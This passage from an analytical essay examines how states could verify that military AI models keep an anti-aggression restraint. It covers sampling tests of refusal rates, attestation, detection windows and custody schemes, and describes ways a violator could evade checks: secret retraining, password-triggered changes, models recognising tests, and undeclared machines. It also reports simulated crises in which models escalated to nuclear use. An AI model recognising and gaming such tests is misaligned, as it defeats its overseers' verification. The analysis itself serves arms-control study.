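Sunk and instalment costs do little to distinguish a peaceful state from an aggressive one. Both kinds of state want to prevent rivals from attacking while they develop powerful AI, and the aggressive state has more to gain because it plans to exploit its advantage later. It will therefore accept any such cost that a peaceful state would accept. Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they penalize aggression itself, but they work only if the penalty exceeds what the aggressor expects to gain.

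Patell and Guest's main objection is what they call the power shift problem. If AI could give a state lasting dominance over its rivals, the gain might exceed any penalty the state could realistically accept in advance. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. Such a country might not care about its reputation, and could try to take its chips back by force. There is also a type shift problem, in which even a sincere promise may not last because leaders are replaced or power changes those who stay.

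By a rough calculation from Gan's formulas, raising the value of sole control from 4 to 40, with everything else fixed, increases the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 32% to 66%. The countries would also be willing to pay for more monitoring, but only because the model assumes that each keeps half of that larger value if both comply. A state that expects to share nothing with its rival would not have this reason to pay more.

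The power shift problem is less severe for ordinary aggression. A state that seizes an island still has to trade and negotiate with other countries, so damage to its reputation could matter. A public model specification would add to that damage, but it would not stop a government willing to retrain a model in secret.

Patell and Guest argue that the signals may not have to be fully convincing. A rival may doubt that AI can bring such dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it to threaten other states' survival. It might also expect any advantage to be temporary. In that case, the promise only has to reduce the rival's fear enough to make a preventive attack look like a bad choice.

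To apply their model, suppose a rival expects to lose 30 units if it goes to war now and 100 if it later loses its sovereignty. It has reason to attack only if it puts the chance of losing its sovereignty above 30%. A signal that lowers its estimate from 40% to 25% would prevent the war, even though the rival would still consider the threat substantial. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why weak evidence can be valuable when a government is close to a decision. The same evidence would not prevent the war if the rival's estimate started at 90%.

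### The danger of false assurance

In The Foreign Service Journal, DeSutter warned against "feel-good verification", arguing that an inspection regime with almost no chance of detecting violations can be worse than useless. It may persuade people that the threat has gone, so they stop looking for other ways to reduce it. The other side may also have more reason to cheat, because it knows inspectors will probably find nothing.

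The detargeting pledge shows how officials can oversell an unverified promise. In *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative*, Waller (1997) quotes Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, saying in December 1994 that Russian missiles "no longer target American cities or citizens". The following month, the commander of Russia's missile forces told an American television programme that his crews could retarget and launch most of the missiles within minutes. Clinton still cited the pledge in his State of the Union address two days later. The statements were misleading, but the harm is harder to identify, since the United States kept a large nuclear force ready to retaliate.

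Gan's payoffs give a rough idea of the trade-off. A country that complies while its rival cheats undetected gets 0.6, worse than the 1.0 it would get from a race with no agreement. If both comply, it gets 2.5. After paying for monitoring at the deterrence threshold, it does better with the agreement if it thinks the chance of its rival cheating is below about 36%. But 0.6 is a fairly mild result for a deceived country. If being deceived meant losing a war, with a payoff of −5, the acceptable chance of cheating would fall to about 11%.

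How much a country loses from false assurance depends partly on what it does after signing. If it keeps its defences and intelligence at the level it would have chosen without the promise, it loses little. But it also gives up some of the benefit, because states often want arms control in order to spend less on defence. The danger is greatest when a government reduces its forces because of a promise it cannot check.

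Lamberth and Scharre call the ability to verify compliance essential to an agreement's long-term success, so they are less optimistic about the long run than their examples might suggest. They note that continuous monitoring could reveal a software update made after inspectors had left, but might also cause a false alarm if a state made an innocent update just before a conflict.

DeSutter wrote that if effective verification is unattainable, officials should say so rather than pretend that it works, and the United States can still pursue the agreement if it serves American interests. She also noted that the United States would normally require much less verification from Britain than from North Korea. This is awkward for an anti-aggression commitment, because the states that would benefit most from one fear an attack from each other and so have the least reason to accept a promise on trust.

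## What would count as a militarily significant violation

Officials have to know what violation they are trying to detect before they can say how far verification falls short. For an anti-aggression commitment, this depends on how the two states define aggression, because a model trained on one definition may help with an operation that counts as aggression under another.

### What aggression means in law

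The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) lists examples of aggression, including invading or bombarding another state, blockading its ports, attacking its armed forces, sending armed bands across its border, and letting a third country attack it from one's own territory. The list is not exhaustive, and it does not mention cyber operations. A state that uses force first, in breach of the UN Charter, has on the face of it committed aggression, but the Security Council may decide otherwise, for example because the act was not of "sufficient gravity". A UN background note, also titled *Definition of Aggression*, points out that the Assembly left out threats, although the Charter bans those too. A model that drafted an ultimatum would therefore not be helping with aggression in this sense.

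The International Criminal Court has been able to prosecute leaders for aggression since July 2018, under a narrower definition. *Ratification and Implementation of the Kampala Amendments on the Crime of Aggression* (2019), a handbook for governments by Liechtenstein's mission to the UN and three partner institutes, explains that the use of force must be a manifest violation of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale. According to crimeofaggression.info's *Definition of the crime of aggression*, the crime includes planning and preparation, but only if the state commits an act of aggression.

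Both definitions measure the gravity of an attack. A state that removes the restraint from its planning model but attacks nobody has not committed aggression under either definition, though it may have broken its AI commitment. The commitment therefore needs its own threshold for violations that happen before any fighting.

Governments also disagree about when a state may strike first. The United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, though Iran had not attacked their territory immediately beforehand. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that some states accept self-defence against an imminent attack, while others, especially in the Global South, accept it only after an attack has occurred. Writers in Just Security, an online law journal, saw a broad consensus building among international lawyers that the operation went beyond self-defence.

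Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 had already divided lawyers. According to an earlier essay in Just Security, Milanovic thought them almost certainly illegal because self-defence requires an attack that has begun or is imminent. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE (2026) argues that Israel could lawfully strike first because Iran's nuclear and missile threat was imminent. Mary Ellen O'Connell of the University of Notre Dame takes a stricter view in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, where she calls all pre-emptive strikes illegal unless the Security Council has authorised them.

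A model trained on O'Connell's reading would refuse to plan any of these strikes, while one trained on the reading in JUSTICE would help with at least the 2025 strikes. If two states signed a commitment without agreeing on which reading applies, inspectors who watched a model plan a pre-emptive strike might not be able to tell whether it was a violation.

Drafters could avoid much of this dispute by listing acts and ignoring motives. They might require a model to refuse to help plan any first use of force on the other party's territory, whatever reason its operators give. Inspectors could test whether it does. But each state would have to give up AI help with pre-emptive strikes, and governments that consider such strikes lawful might not agree to that.

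During the Cold War, Soviet negotiators usually wanted to settle what an agreement would limit before discussing inspection, and American negotiators wanted the reverse. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of Krass's book, quotes a Soviet ambassador who compared the American approach to arguing over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Defining the limits first seems more practical for an AI commitment, because developers cannot train a model to refuse something that nobody has defined.

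### Four ways to set the threshold

Even if the two states agree on a list of forbidden acts, they still have to decide how much loss of restraint would be militarily significant.

The parties could set the threshold as a number or share of fielded systems, much as treaties limited warheads and the IAEA defined significant quantities of plutonium. This threshold would cover an army that removed the restraint from a large fleet of drones. If one drone in ten ran an altered model, inspectors who checked 30 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. They could run these checks themselves, provided they trusted the hardware that reported which model was running.

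The number of copies of a piece of software is a poor guide to its importance. One planning model at headquarters can serve an entire general staff. If it runs on one of 10,000 machines, a random sample of 30 has only a 0.3% chance of including it. A low count may also rise, since a state can copy an altered model to thousands of machines.

A threshold based on function would catch the headquarters model, because it would count a single altered system as significant if that system did one of a few dangerous jobs, such as nuclear command, strike planning or offensive cyber operations. This threshold would be difficult to apply because one system may do several jobs. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon strategy for joining up command networks, in which AI sorts incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. One of the strategy's five priorities is to bring nuclear command and communications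 into the same effort. Contractors have also built software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes sequences of steps for an attack.

An army could move a model from logistics to strike planning without changing any of its weights. A model that looks for flaws in a state's own computer networks so that engineers can fix them could also look for flaws in a rival's. Only the owner knows for certain what each system is used for. Inspectors could trace a system's connections, as Mittelsteadt suggested for armed drones, but they would need access to the places a state most wants to keep closed.

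Good behaviour in one function is also weak evidence of good behaviour in another. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. Inspectors would therefore need a separate test for each function. For strike planning, they might adapt the method of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which scored the legal and moral risk of the targets that three models chose across 90 simulations.

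States could instead set the threshold as a change in how often a model refuses forbidden requests. If a model that used to refuse 99% of them now refuses 80%, the drop would count whether it came from retraining, an added adapter or new instructions. Anyone who can question the model can measure this, including the state that owns it, so a government could find and fix a fault before its rival complained. But the measure would miss a change that only a password reveals. It could also miss a narrow change, because a model that had stopped refusing only requests about one disputed island might still refuse 99% of the requests in a broad test.

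Timing affects how much any of these changes matters. A state that removes a model's restraint in a quiet year may be doing research, but if it is also massing troops, it is probably preparing to use the model. The two governments could agree to treat any unexplained change to a military model during a crisis as significant, however small. Dated records from the hardware would show when the model changed. But the governments would have to agree that a crisis existed, and the one planning an attack would probably deny it. Lamberth and Scharre worried about innocent updates made just before a conflict, and the rule would treat those as significant too. It would also miss a state that altered a model in peacetime and kept it in reserve.

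A workable threshold would probably sort AI systems by function first, then apply the other measures within each function. For nuclear command and strike planning, a clear fall in one system's refusal rate could count as militarily significant. For drones, the parties could set a minimum share of the fleet that must be affected, and they could lower it in a crisis.

### Whether the violator needs its AI

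Nitze's definition also refers to the benefit the violator gets. A state that removes its models' restraint gains only what the altered models add to its other means of attack, which include people, ordinary software and other models. If those other means would work almost as well, the violation has little military significance, even if the state has removed the restraint from every model in its army.

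Armies can plan invasions without AI, so an altered model that plans faster may not let a violator attack sooner. Suppose staff officers need 60 days to plan a landing and the model needs two. If assembling the ships and troops takes 90 days, the officers can finish planning in that time, and using the model doesn't make the landing happen any sooner. The model's plan might be better, which could matter a great deal, but a rival would find that hard to estimate.

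People are a worse substitute for AI in work that depends on speed or numbers. A state might need AI to direct thousands of drones at once, or to search a rival's networks for weaknesses within hours. Ordinary software can fly a missile to fixed coordinates, but it copes less well with situations its programmers did not foresee. A loss of restraint in AI that does such work is therefore more likely to be militarily significant than one in a model that drafts plans for officers to read.

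The attacker could also use a different model. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, note incentives to use openly available models, which may have less safety training. If an army can download a capable model and remove its refusals, it doesn't need to tamper with the approved one. Inspectors could then find the approved model's restraint intact and learn little about whether the army could attack.

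Military dependence on AI models can grow without anyone planning it. Rivera and colleagues recount that the Pentagon was already testing five language models for military planning in 2023. They warn that officials who rely on such advice may come to carry it out with minimal deliberation, effectively leaving the model in charge. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues point out that models may still shape the assessments and options those humans see. An army could keep people formally in charge while gradually losing the ability to plan without its models.

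A rival could look for signs that an army can still operate without its AI, such as whether it still trains planning officers and holds exercises with the AI switched off. These are rough indicators, and a state could stage an exercise.

By the dependence test, an army that could attack nearly as well without AI would gain little by breaking the commitment, but the commitment would also do little to restrain it. As armies come to depend on AI, the commitment becomes more valuable, but they also gain more by breaking it.

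### How unaltered models behave in simulated crises

An approved model may also do forbidden things without anyone tampering with it. Several groups have tested how models act in fictional crises. None of those models had been trained to follow an anti-aggression commitment, so the results show how ordinary models behave and are only weak evidence of how a restrained one would.

In the 2024 experiment that Fujimoto and Benz describe, now mainly of historical interest, Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could take up to three actions, besides sending messages. The researchers repeated this ten times for each of five models in each of three starting situations: a neutral one, one that followed an invasion, and one that followed a cyberattack. Four of the models had safety training. The fifth, GPT-4-Base, had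 none, so the experiment offers a rare comparison between models with some restraint and a model without it. These are the averages for the neutral situation:

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| GPT-4-Base (no safety training) | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

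GPT-4-Base took nuclear actions clearly more often than the other models, and once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." But the escalation score, which weights every action by its severity, was slightly higher for the safety-trained GPT-3.5 in all three situations, so inspectors who relied on that score would have flagged the wrong model. GPT-4-Base also lacked training in following instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

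The figures also depend on the unit. Only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, but each simulation involved hundreds of actions, so the model averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. A treaty that set a permitted failure rate would have to state whether the rate was per action or per crisis.

*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 newer models. Fujimoto and Benz report that the results were similar and that enhanced reasoning did not reduce the risk. A state therefore could not assume that a model with better reasoning would fail less often.

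Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something to the other side.

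GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, though nobody had altered the model in between. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the scenarios' other details. Still, inspectors who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises might have taken its behaviour under a deadline as proof that it had been retrained. Tests of how a model will act in a crisis should therefore include deadlines from the start.

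Payne's games also included accidents, in which the rules replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent a misunderstanding or a technical failure. Only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games. A player reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. Accidents caused the other two cases, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another. Its opponents saw only the outcome. A government that saw a rival's AI system do something forbidden would likewise see only the outcome, which could be the result of retraining, a fault or an operator's mistake.

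Jensen and colleagues used a simpler method. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and asked each question five times with the options reordered, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers but to threaten their use in 8% to 22%. The models very rarely refused to answer, so developers would have to train them to refuse in the way a commitment would require.

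Because of the gap between use and threats, the number of violations counted depends heavily on how aggression is defined. The General Assembly's definition omits threats, so a nuclear threat would not count as aggression. If the two states also banned threats, the share of the same model's answers that are forbidden could rise from almost none to one in five.

The answers also varied with the country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised one model's rate by 8 percentage points. The two governments would therefore have to agree on the wording of the test, including which countries it names, before they could compare results.

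### Telling a violation from an ordinary failure

An approved model will sometimes take a forbidden action, so one such action cannot prove a violation. Inspectors have to check whether a model takes forbidden actions much more often than the approved version did.

Suppose that a compliant model takes a forbidden action in 1% of scenarios and an altered one does so in 20%. Inspectors run 50 independent scenarios and raise an alarm if they see three or more forbidden actions. They would expect to see 0.5 from the compliant model and 10 from the altered one. If *p* is the chance of a forbidden action in one scenario, the chance of seeing fewer than three is

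(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ + 50*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁹ + 1,225*p*²(1 − *p*)⁴⁸.

The three terms are the chances of seeing none, one and two. With *p* = 0.01 the total is about 98.6%, so the inspectors would falsely accuse a compliant state about 1.4% of the time. With *p* = 0.2 the total is about 0.1%, which is the chance that they would miss the altered model.

Regular testing would make false alarms more likely. If inspectors ran the test every month for five years, a compliant state would have a 57% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. Inspectors could reduce this risk by repeating a failed test with 50 new scenarios before accusing anyone. A compliant model would fail both tests about 0.02% of the time, while the altered model would fail both more than 99% of the time.

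A smaller change is harder to detect. If the altered model took a forbidden action in only 5% of scenarios, the original test would miss it 54% of the time. With 500 scenarios and an alarm at 13 forbidden actions, the rates of false alarms and missed detections would both fall below 0.5%. Running a few hundred more scenarios is easy when the subject is a computer program.

The scenarios have to be independent, and repeating a question does not make a new scenario. Suppose the inspectors asked about each of ten scenarios five times, and the model always gave the same answer to the same scenario. One forbidden answer would then count as five and set off the alarm. The false alarm rate would rise to about 10%, and the chance of missing the altered model to about 11%. Real models fall somewhere between full independence and exact repetition. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions, all five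 answers agreed only 43% of the time, so one answer is weak evidence about a model, but answers to the same scenario are still related. They therefore treated the scenario as the unit of analysis. Their benchmark has 76 crisis scenarios, enough for one such test, but they have published them, so a state could train its model to pass. Inspectors would need to write their own scenarios and keep them secret.

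The 1% failure rate is the most optimistic assumption in the example. A compliant model that failed in 10% of scenarios would set off the alarm about 89% of the time. The state would first have to train its model to fail rarely, and both governments would have to measure the approved version's failure rate with and without deadlines.

These preparations are demanding, but sample size is not the obstacle. The calculation is valid only if the tested model is the one deployed and behaves for inspectors as it would in use, and models can often recognise a test. If either assumption is false, running 5,000 scenarios instead of 50 would not make the result more reliable.

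## Whether a violation can be detected in time when retraining takes days

Even if inspectors can tell an altered model from an approved one, Nitze's definition requires them to do so early enough for a response to deny the violator any benefit from the change. A new Soviet missile took about ten years to get from research to deployment, whereas engineers can retrain a model in an afternoon. But an army gains nothing from the new weights until it installs and uses them, so the whole violation takes longer than the retraining.

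### How long each stage takes

A state that wanted its AI to help with an attack would have to retrain, test and approve a model, distribute it to the systems that need it, and adapt its plans and crews before using the model. The best public evidence on how long this takes comes from the United States, whose armed forces spent much of 2026 changing their AI models.

By the earlier figures, 16 chips would finish the computing needed to retrain a model with a trillion weights in under three hours. Collecting examples and correcting failed attempts might add a few days.

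Testing a model can take much longer than retraining it. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the American military's AI portal, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). But ChatGPT was new to the portal, and an army that retrained a model it was already running could probably skip most of the security tests. It would still want to know whether the new version planned as well as the old one, which it could find out in days by giving both the same exercises.

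The officials in charge decide how long approval takes. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, adopted an AI strategy that treats testing, certification and permission to run software on military networks as possible "blockers" to remove. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in law. The strategy requires officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

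Under the strategy, the armed forces should also be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and the department is to make this a main criterion when it buys models. ChatGPT's late arrival suggests that deployment takes longer in practice. But a retrained version of a model already in place could be distributed as an ordinary software update, which might take hours on a connected network.

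Adapting to a different company's model has taken longest. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Defense Department insisted on using them for all lawful purposes, and after talks broke down early in the year it declared the company a supply chain risk. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, Palantir's battlefield software, had moved months earlier.

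This is probably the closest real case to a state removing limits from its military AI, and it took more than six months. But it is a poor guide to how long a secret violation would take. The dispute was over contract terms, and the department was openly replacing one company's product throughout its classified systems. A violator could retrain the model it already had and leave everything around it unchanged. It would also only need to change the systems that mattered for the attack, and Maven's early move shows that an army can switch important systems first.

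| Stage | American experience in 2026 | Rough time for a prepared violator |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No public figure | Hours to two days |
| Testing | Months of security tests for ChatGPT | Two or three days |
| Approval | Monthly board that can waive requirements | A day |
| Distribution | Target of 30 days after public release | Hours to a day |
| Adapting plans and crews | More than six months to change suppliers | None to two days if the software looks the same |
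| Use | Not applicable | Depends on the attack |

The estimates in the last column are guesses, but together they suggest about a week between the start of retraining and the first use.

Inspectors may have even less than a week. A state could retrain, test and approve a model long before it needed one, and store the weights. It would then be in breach for months, which in principle gives inspectors more time, but they would have very little to notice until somebody installed the model. The IAEA plans for a state that has prepared similarly, and according to the glossary that Cochran quotes, detection time should then roughly match conversion time. The agency may accept a longer detection time where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The equivalent for AI would be a finding that no undeclared model exists, which is what inspectors are least able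 to establish. Without that finding, they would have to plan for a violation that takes about a day.

### Which stages the other side could see

Missile testing gave the United States much of its warning time. In *SALT II*, Milburn and Watman called it "lengthy and highly visible" and thought efforts to hide it were visible too. Prototypes had to travel to known sites, where analysts could watch the preparations and pick up the radio traffic.

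An army can test a model indoors, on the computers it used for the retraining. Approval happens in an office, and a rival would learn of it only from an informant or an intercepted message. A rival can detect distribution if attestation covers the machines that receive the model, because they would report a different hash. It may also notice forces adapting to the new model if crews need new training or commanders hold exercises.

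In Milburn and Watman's calculation, a cheater who faces a 50% chance of detection at each of four stages has a 6% chance of escaping. At the same detection rate, the chance of escape is 50% if inspectors can see only distribution, and 25% if they can also see adaptation. To bring it back to 6%, they would need a 94% chance of detection at a single stage or 75% at each of two.

The 25% figure is optimistic because adaptation comes so late that detecting a violation at that stage might leave no time to respond. In that case, only detection during distribution would help, and the violator's chance of success would be 50% again.

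A 50% chance of detection is also a poor summary for distribution, because the chance depends on the machine. Inspectors should notice almost every unapproved model on machines with sound attestation but almost none on machines outside the scheme. A violator that knows which machines the scheme covers would use the others, so its chance of avoiding detection could be much higher than 50%.

Legitimate updates would keep inspectors busy in the meantime. GenAI.mil offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. If each company released a new version every two months, inspectors would have 18 a year to examine. Inspectors would have to finish each one within a month, usually while working on another, for the American forces to meet their 30-day target. If they fell behind, they would have to delay military updates or approve models they had not properly examined.

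### A window of one week

The model in which Gan analyses a pause in AI development can turn a short window into a required rate of detection. Gan built it for secret advances in capability that take months to pay off, so applying it to retraining goes well beyond its author's case. With the payoffs in Gan's main example, deterring a breakout takes at least *m* = 0.383/*w* findings a month, where *w* is the response window in months. A week is about 0.23 months, so

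*m* = 0.383 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 1.7 findings a month.

If retraining takes a week, or 0.23 months, inspectors would need ln(10) ÷ 0.23, or about 10 findings a month, to hold a breakout's chance of success to 10%. This is about 52 times the rate needed with a 12-month window, and 30 times the most that the two countries would pay for. A rate of about 1.7 findings a month would give only a 32% chance of discovering the violation within the week.

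| Response window | Findings a month to deter a breakout | Findings a month to hold its success to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.032 | 0.19 |
| 6.89 months (the shortest the countries would pay to monitor) | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| One month | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| One week | 1.7 | 10 |
| One day | 12 | 70 |

If the countries bought all the monitoring they were willing to pay for, they would have just over a 1% chance of detecting a one-week violation in time.

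Deterrence with a one-week window would take about 20 findings a year, and more inspections than that, because many inspections of a cheating state would find nothing. By comparison, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They never agreed on such a ban.

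The response also has to fit within the week. Gan subtracts the time a country needs to restart its own programme from the time its rival needs to catch up. If a response to retraining took two days, the window would shrink to five days and the required rate would rise to 2.3 findings a month. If the response took a week, no amount of monitoring would be enough. Gan reaches the same limit for two equally capable countries when simply getting ahead is decisive, because a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead.

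The required rate also depends on other features of retraining. In the earlier variation on Gan's example, where a cheater loses little when discovered, deterrence with a one-week window would require about 6.5 findings a month.

Gan's findings, however, arrive at random and are expensive, like tips from informants or the results of an audit. Attestation is regular and automatic. A machine that reports its hash every hour sends about 730 reports a month, and each extra report costs almost nothing. The one-week figures are therefore much less worrying for machines inside the scheme. To find an undeclared machine, the rival would depend on informants and other intelligence. If these sources found such a machine once every two years on average, the chance of finding it would be 39% within a year but only 1% within a week.

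### Whether the other side could answer in kind

A short detection window might be tolerable if the response were just as fast. A state that discovered its rival's retraining could lift the restraint on its own models within days. One of Milburn and Watman's options for dealing with suspicious Soviet behaviour was to threaten a reciprocal violation, limited to the same kind of activity. Baker and colleagues also list reciprocal non-compliance among the possible responses to a serious breach of an AI agreement, along with sanctions and export controls, which would usually take much longer to work.

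Responding to a violation in kind works best when the violation's benefit builds up gradually. Suppose a state uses an unrestrained model to search its rival's computer networks for weaknesses, and needs 60 days to find enough for a serious attack. If the rival discovers this on day 20 and takes ten days to field its own unrestrained model, both sides are searching from day 30. The violator keeps a 30-day head start, but it can no longer expect to remain the only one with such an attack ready.

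The rival must be able to field its model that quickly, and the American change of suppliers shows that an unprepared force can take months. The rival could keep an unrestrained model in storage. But storing one is a violation if the agreement forbids such models, and if it permits them, each side is ready to break out of the agreement. It might be safer to store only the training examples and rehearse the retraining procedure, though this would add a few days in an emergency.

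Lifting its own restraint in response does little to protect a state from a first strike. An anti-aggression commitment already lets the state use AI for defence, so lifting the restraint mainly adds to its ability to attack. If the violator has already seized an island, the victim's unrestrained model cannot undo the seizure. If the strike destroys command posts and data centres, the victim may have nothing left to run the model on. The threat of retaliation may still deter the attacker, but the victim would not need to lift the restraint to retaliate, because a restrained model should be willing to help with lawful self-defence. The detargeting pledge was equally easy for both sides to reverse, but each also had a large nuclear force with which to retaliate.

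Speed also increases the risk of responding to a mistake. To fit within a one-week window, inspectors would have to test models at least weekly. With the 50-scenario test described earlier, a compliant state would then have a 51% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year. Repeating each failed test with new scenarios would cut this to about 1% and could take only hours.

Finding out why a model had really changed would take longer. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly forceful steps: asking for clarification, investigating, demanding more intrusive checks, demanding a pause of the computers involved, and imposing partial penalties. Taking these in order could easily take a week. The parties could instead agree to pause the suspect system first and investigate afterwards. A government about to attack would refuse, and its rival could treat the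 refusal as a sign of guilt, as Baker and colleagues note can be done in nuclear inspections. But an innocent government that feared an attack might refuse too.

### Warning from preparations for an attack

A state may not need to notice the retraining if it can see the attack coming. An invasion by sea takes ships, fuel, ammunition and troops, which took 90 days to assemble in the earlier example of a landing. A rival that noticed the build-up on day 30 would have 60 days to prepare, even if it had missed the retraining. Much of the equipment that Milburn and Watman described would help detect a build-up, since satellites that monitored Soviet transport networks for treaty violations could also see an army moving.

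This warning is most reliable for large operations with heavy equipment. It may fail when the attacker's forces are already in position, or when the attack needs no movement at all. Hackers can start a cyber operation from an office, and drones stored near a border might need only new software. In its strategy, the Department of War aims to shorten such preparations. One project is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and another to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to carrying out strikes.

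Exercises are harder to interpret, because an army can rehearse a landing many times before it carries one out. Here, evidence of retraining could add something to what satellites show. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbour's exercise is cover for an attack. It then learns that the neighbour has made an unapproved change to its planning model. If it would expect to see such a change before 60% of attacks and during 10% of ordinary exercises, the chance of an attack becomes

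(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4.

These numbers are invented, but a rise from 10% to 40% might persuade a government to call up reserves. If the neighbour's army were careless about approvals and made unapproved changes during a quarter of its ordinary exercises, the same finding would raise the chance of an attack only to 21%.

A state that relies entirely on signs of mobilisation gains little from the AI commitment. It would watch its neighbour's ports anyway, and it would still depend on its ordinary defences to stop an attacker from taking the island. Verification adds to its security only if a finding about the model leads it to prepare sooner than it would have from watching ships alone.

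### Changing the timetable

Cold War negotiators gained time to detect violations by banning visible steps such as flight tests. An AI agreement could try to speed up detection or slow the violation down.

Continuous attestation would speed up detection. Daley argues that if a monitoring regime detects a forbidden training run only after the state has trained and copied the model, it "provides information, not a warning". He proposes attestation during training, a fast challenge procedure, and consequences that escalate in steps. His example is a large training run, which might last long enough to interrupt. Nobody could organise a diplomatic challenge during a three-hour retraining run, so it would be more useful to attest which models machines are running.

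This works on connected machines with trustworthy hardware. But Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind from Intel and AMD. A state that discovered another vulnerability could keep it secret until it wanted to attack.

Machines also lose contact for innocent reasons. If each of 10,000 machines did so once a year, inspectors would see about 27 cases a day. They would have to allow some time for repairs, and each day allowed would use up a seventh of a one-week window. A submarine at sea might not report for weeks, which is longer than the whole window.

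Frequent reports also carry risks for the state that sends them. Daley warns that even a narrow series of attestations can reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that records of outages can show how reliable a country's computers are. The same records might show when an army's forces were updating and how many machines were working. A government that feared this would want to report less, which would leave its rival less certain and inclined to ask for more.

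Another option is a licensing system, described by Baker and colleagues, in which a chip slows itself down unless it regularly receives signed confirmation that it is complying. An undeclared machine would soon become useless, provided its chips had this feature and nobody had disabled it. But a rival that controlled the confirmations could cripple an army's AI at the start of a war. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a version in which a state licenses its own chips, and its rival can see the licences but cannot veto them. This would prevent the rival from disabling the chips, but a violator could keep issuing licences after it was caught, so the arrangement would provide warning without delaying the attack.

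The parties could also require a waiting period between announcing a new model and fielding it. This would give inspectors time to test the announced version and simplify their work, because any unannounced change would be a violation whatever its effect on the model. But a state that meant to cheat would ignore the rule. The waiting period would delay such a state only if its hardware blocked new weights until the period was over.

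A 30-day wait would extend the original one-week window to about 37 days and lower the rate needed for deterrence to 0.32 findings a month, still nearly six times what Gan's countries would pay for. The wait would have to be more than six months for the window to reach the 6.89 months they would pay to monitor. The Department of War would be unlikely to accept that, because its strategy rules out working with models that are "months or years old". Armies would also want an exception for urgent repairs, but a cheater could exploit that exception. The agreement could instead let an army return to an earlier approved version without waiting.

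Joint custody would be the most restrictive arrangement. Both states would hold part of the key to each approved model, so neither could alter or replace the protected copy alone. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar idea, encrypting weights so that only specially equipped chips can read them. If the hardware worked as intended, a violator would have to break into it, which the other side could notice at once, unlike a quiet software change.

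Custody would have to begin before anyone, including the company that trained the model, could keep a spare copy. It would also give each state a veto over changes that the other might need urgently in wartime. Current American policy is at odds with such an arrangement, since the Department of War's strategy requires models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

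Even perfect custody covers only the approved models. A violator could connect a model from outside the scheme to its military systems. Doing this across a whole force might take months, as the American change of suppliers did, and the window for detection would then be close to the 6.89 months in Gan's example. Connecting one model at one headquarters could take far less time.

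## What the treaty record shows about late detection and response

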